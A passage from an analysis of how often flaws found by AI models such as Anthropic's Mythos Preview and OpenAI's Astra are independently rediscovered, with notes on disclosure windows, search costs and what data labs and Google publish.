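There is some evidence of rediscovery in the dates. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In a similar case involving the encryption library OpenSSL, Garrity notes, AISLE found a flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. These cases come closer than most to showing what would have happened without Anthropic's reports, since other people repaired the flaws without them. (A maintainer can also remove a flaw by accident while rewriting code, so some of the 18 may not be rediscoveries.)

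The ledger listed 202 fixed findings at the time. If the 18 are among them, other people had fixed 9% before hearing from Anthropic. If Anthropic took an average of 60 days to report those 202 findings, the rediscovery rate would be about 0.57 a year. But the 60 days is a guess, and fixed flaws aren't a fair sample of all the flaws Anthropic was holding, because a flaw that someone else has already fixed is more likely to be on the list. Researchers could use Anthropic's backlog for the same purpose as RAND's private stock if they had the discovery and report dates for every finding, including those still unfixed.

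The company has published search costs for only a few projects, such as the roughly $10,000 that Carlini and colleagues spent on several hundred runs over the video program FFmpeg. They also compared Mythos Preview with older models on the same projects. They reported the number and severity of the crashes each model caused, but not how many flaws the newer and older models had both found. Total crashes can double whether the newer model finds all of the flaws the older one found or almost none of them.

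The shorter disclosure periods planned for January 2027 will affect any count of duplicates. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts them from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. At the higher rate, outsiders would rediscover a third of the flaws within 90 days but only 13% within 30. The recorded share of duplicates could therefore fall by more than half even if people found flaws as quickly as before, so Anthropic would need to publish the waiting times along with the duplicates.

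Google releases different information. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) says that since July 2025, Google's Project Zero team has announced each report within a week, naming the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. This gives outsiders a reliable date while the flaw is still private, but not enough detail to tell whether a second report concerns the same flaw. Google's comparison of Fuzzilli and Big Sleep also partly provides the fourth item in the table, because it shows how much the flaws found by an older kind of tool overlap with those found by a language model, but it covers only one program and leaves out the cost.

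In its post on Astra, OpenAI reports the model's scores and its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, but little about individual flaws. OpenAI says that Astra found and used two zero-days during the V8 test, and that the company was disclosing them to the maintainers. It doesn't say when Astra found each flaw or how much searching it took. Google runs Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on V8 every day, so its engineers could check whether either tool had already reported the same two flaws, or went on to report them before they were fixed.
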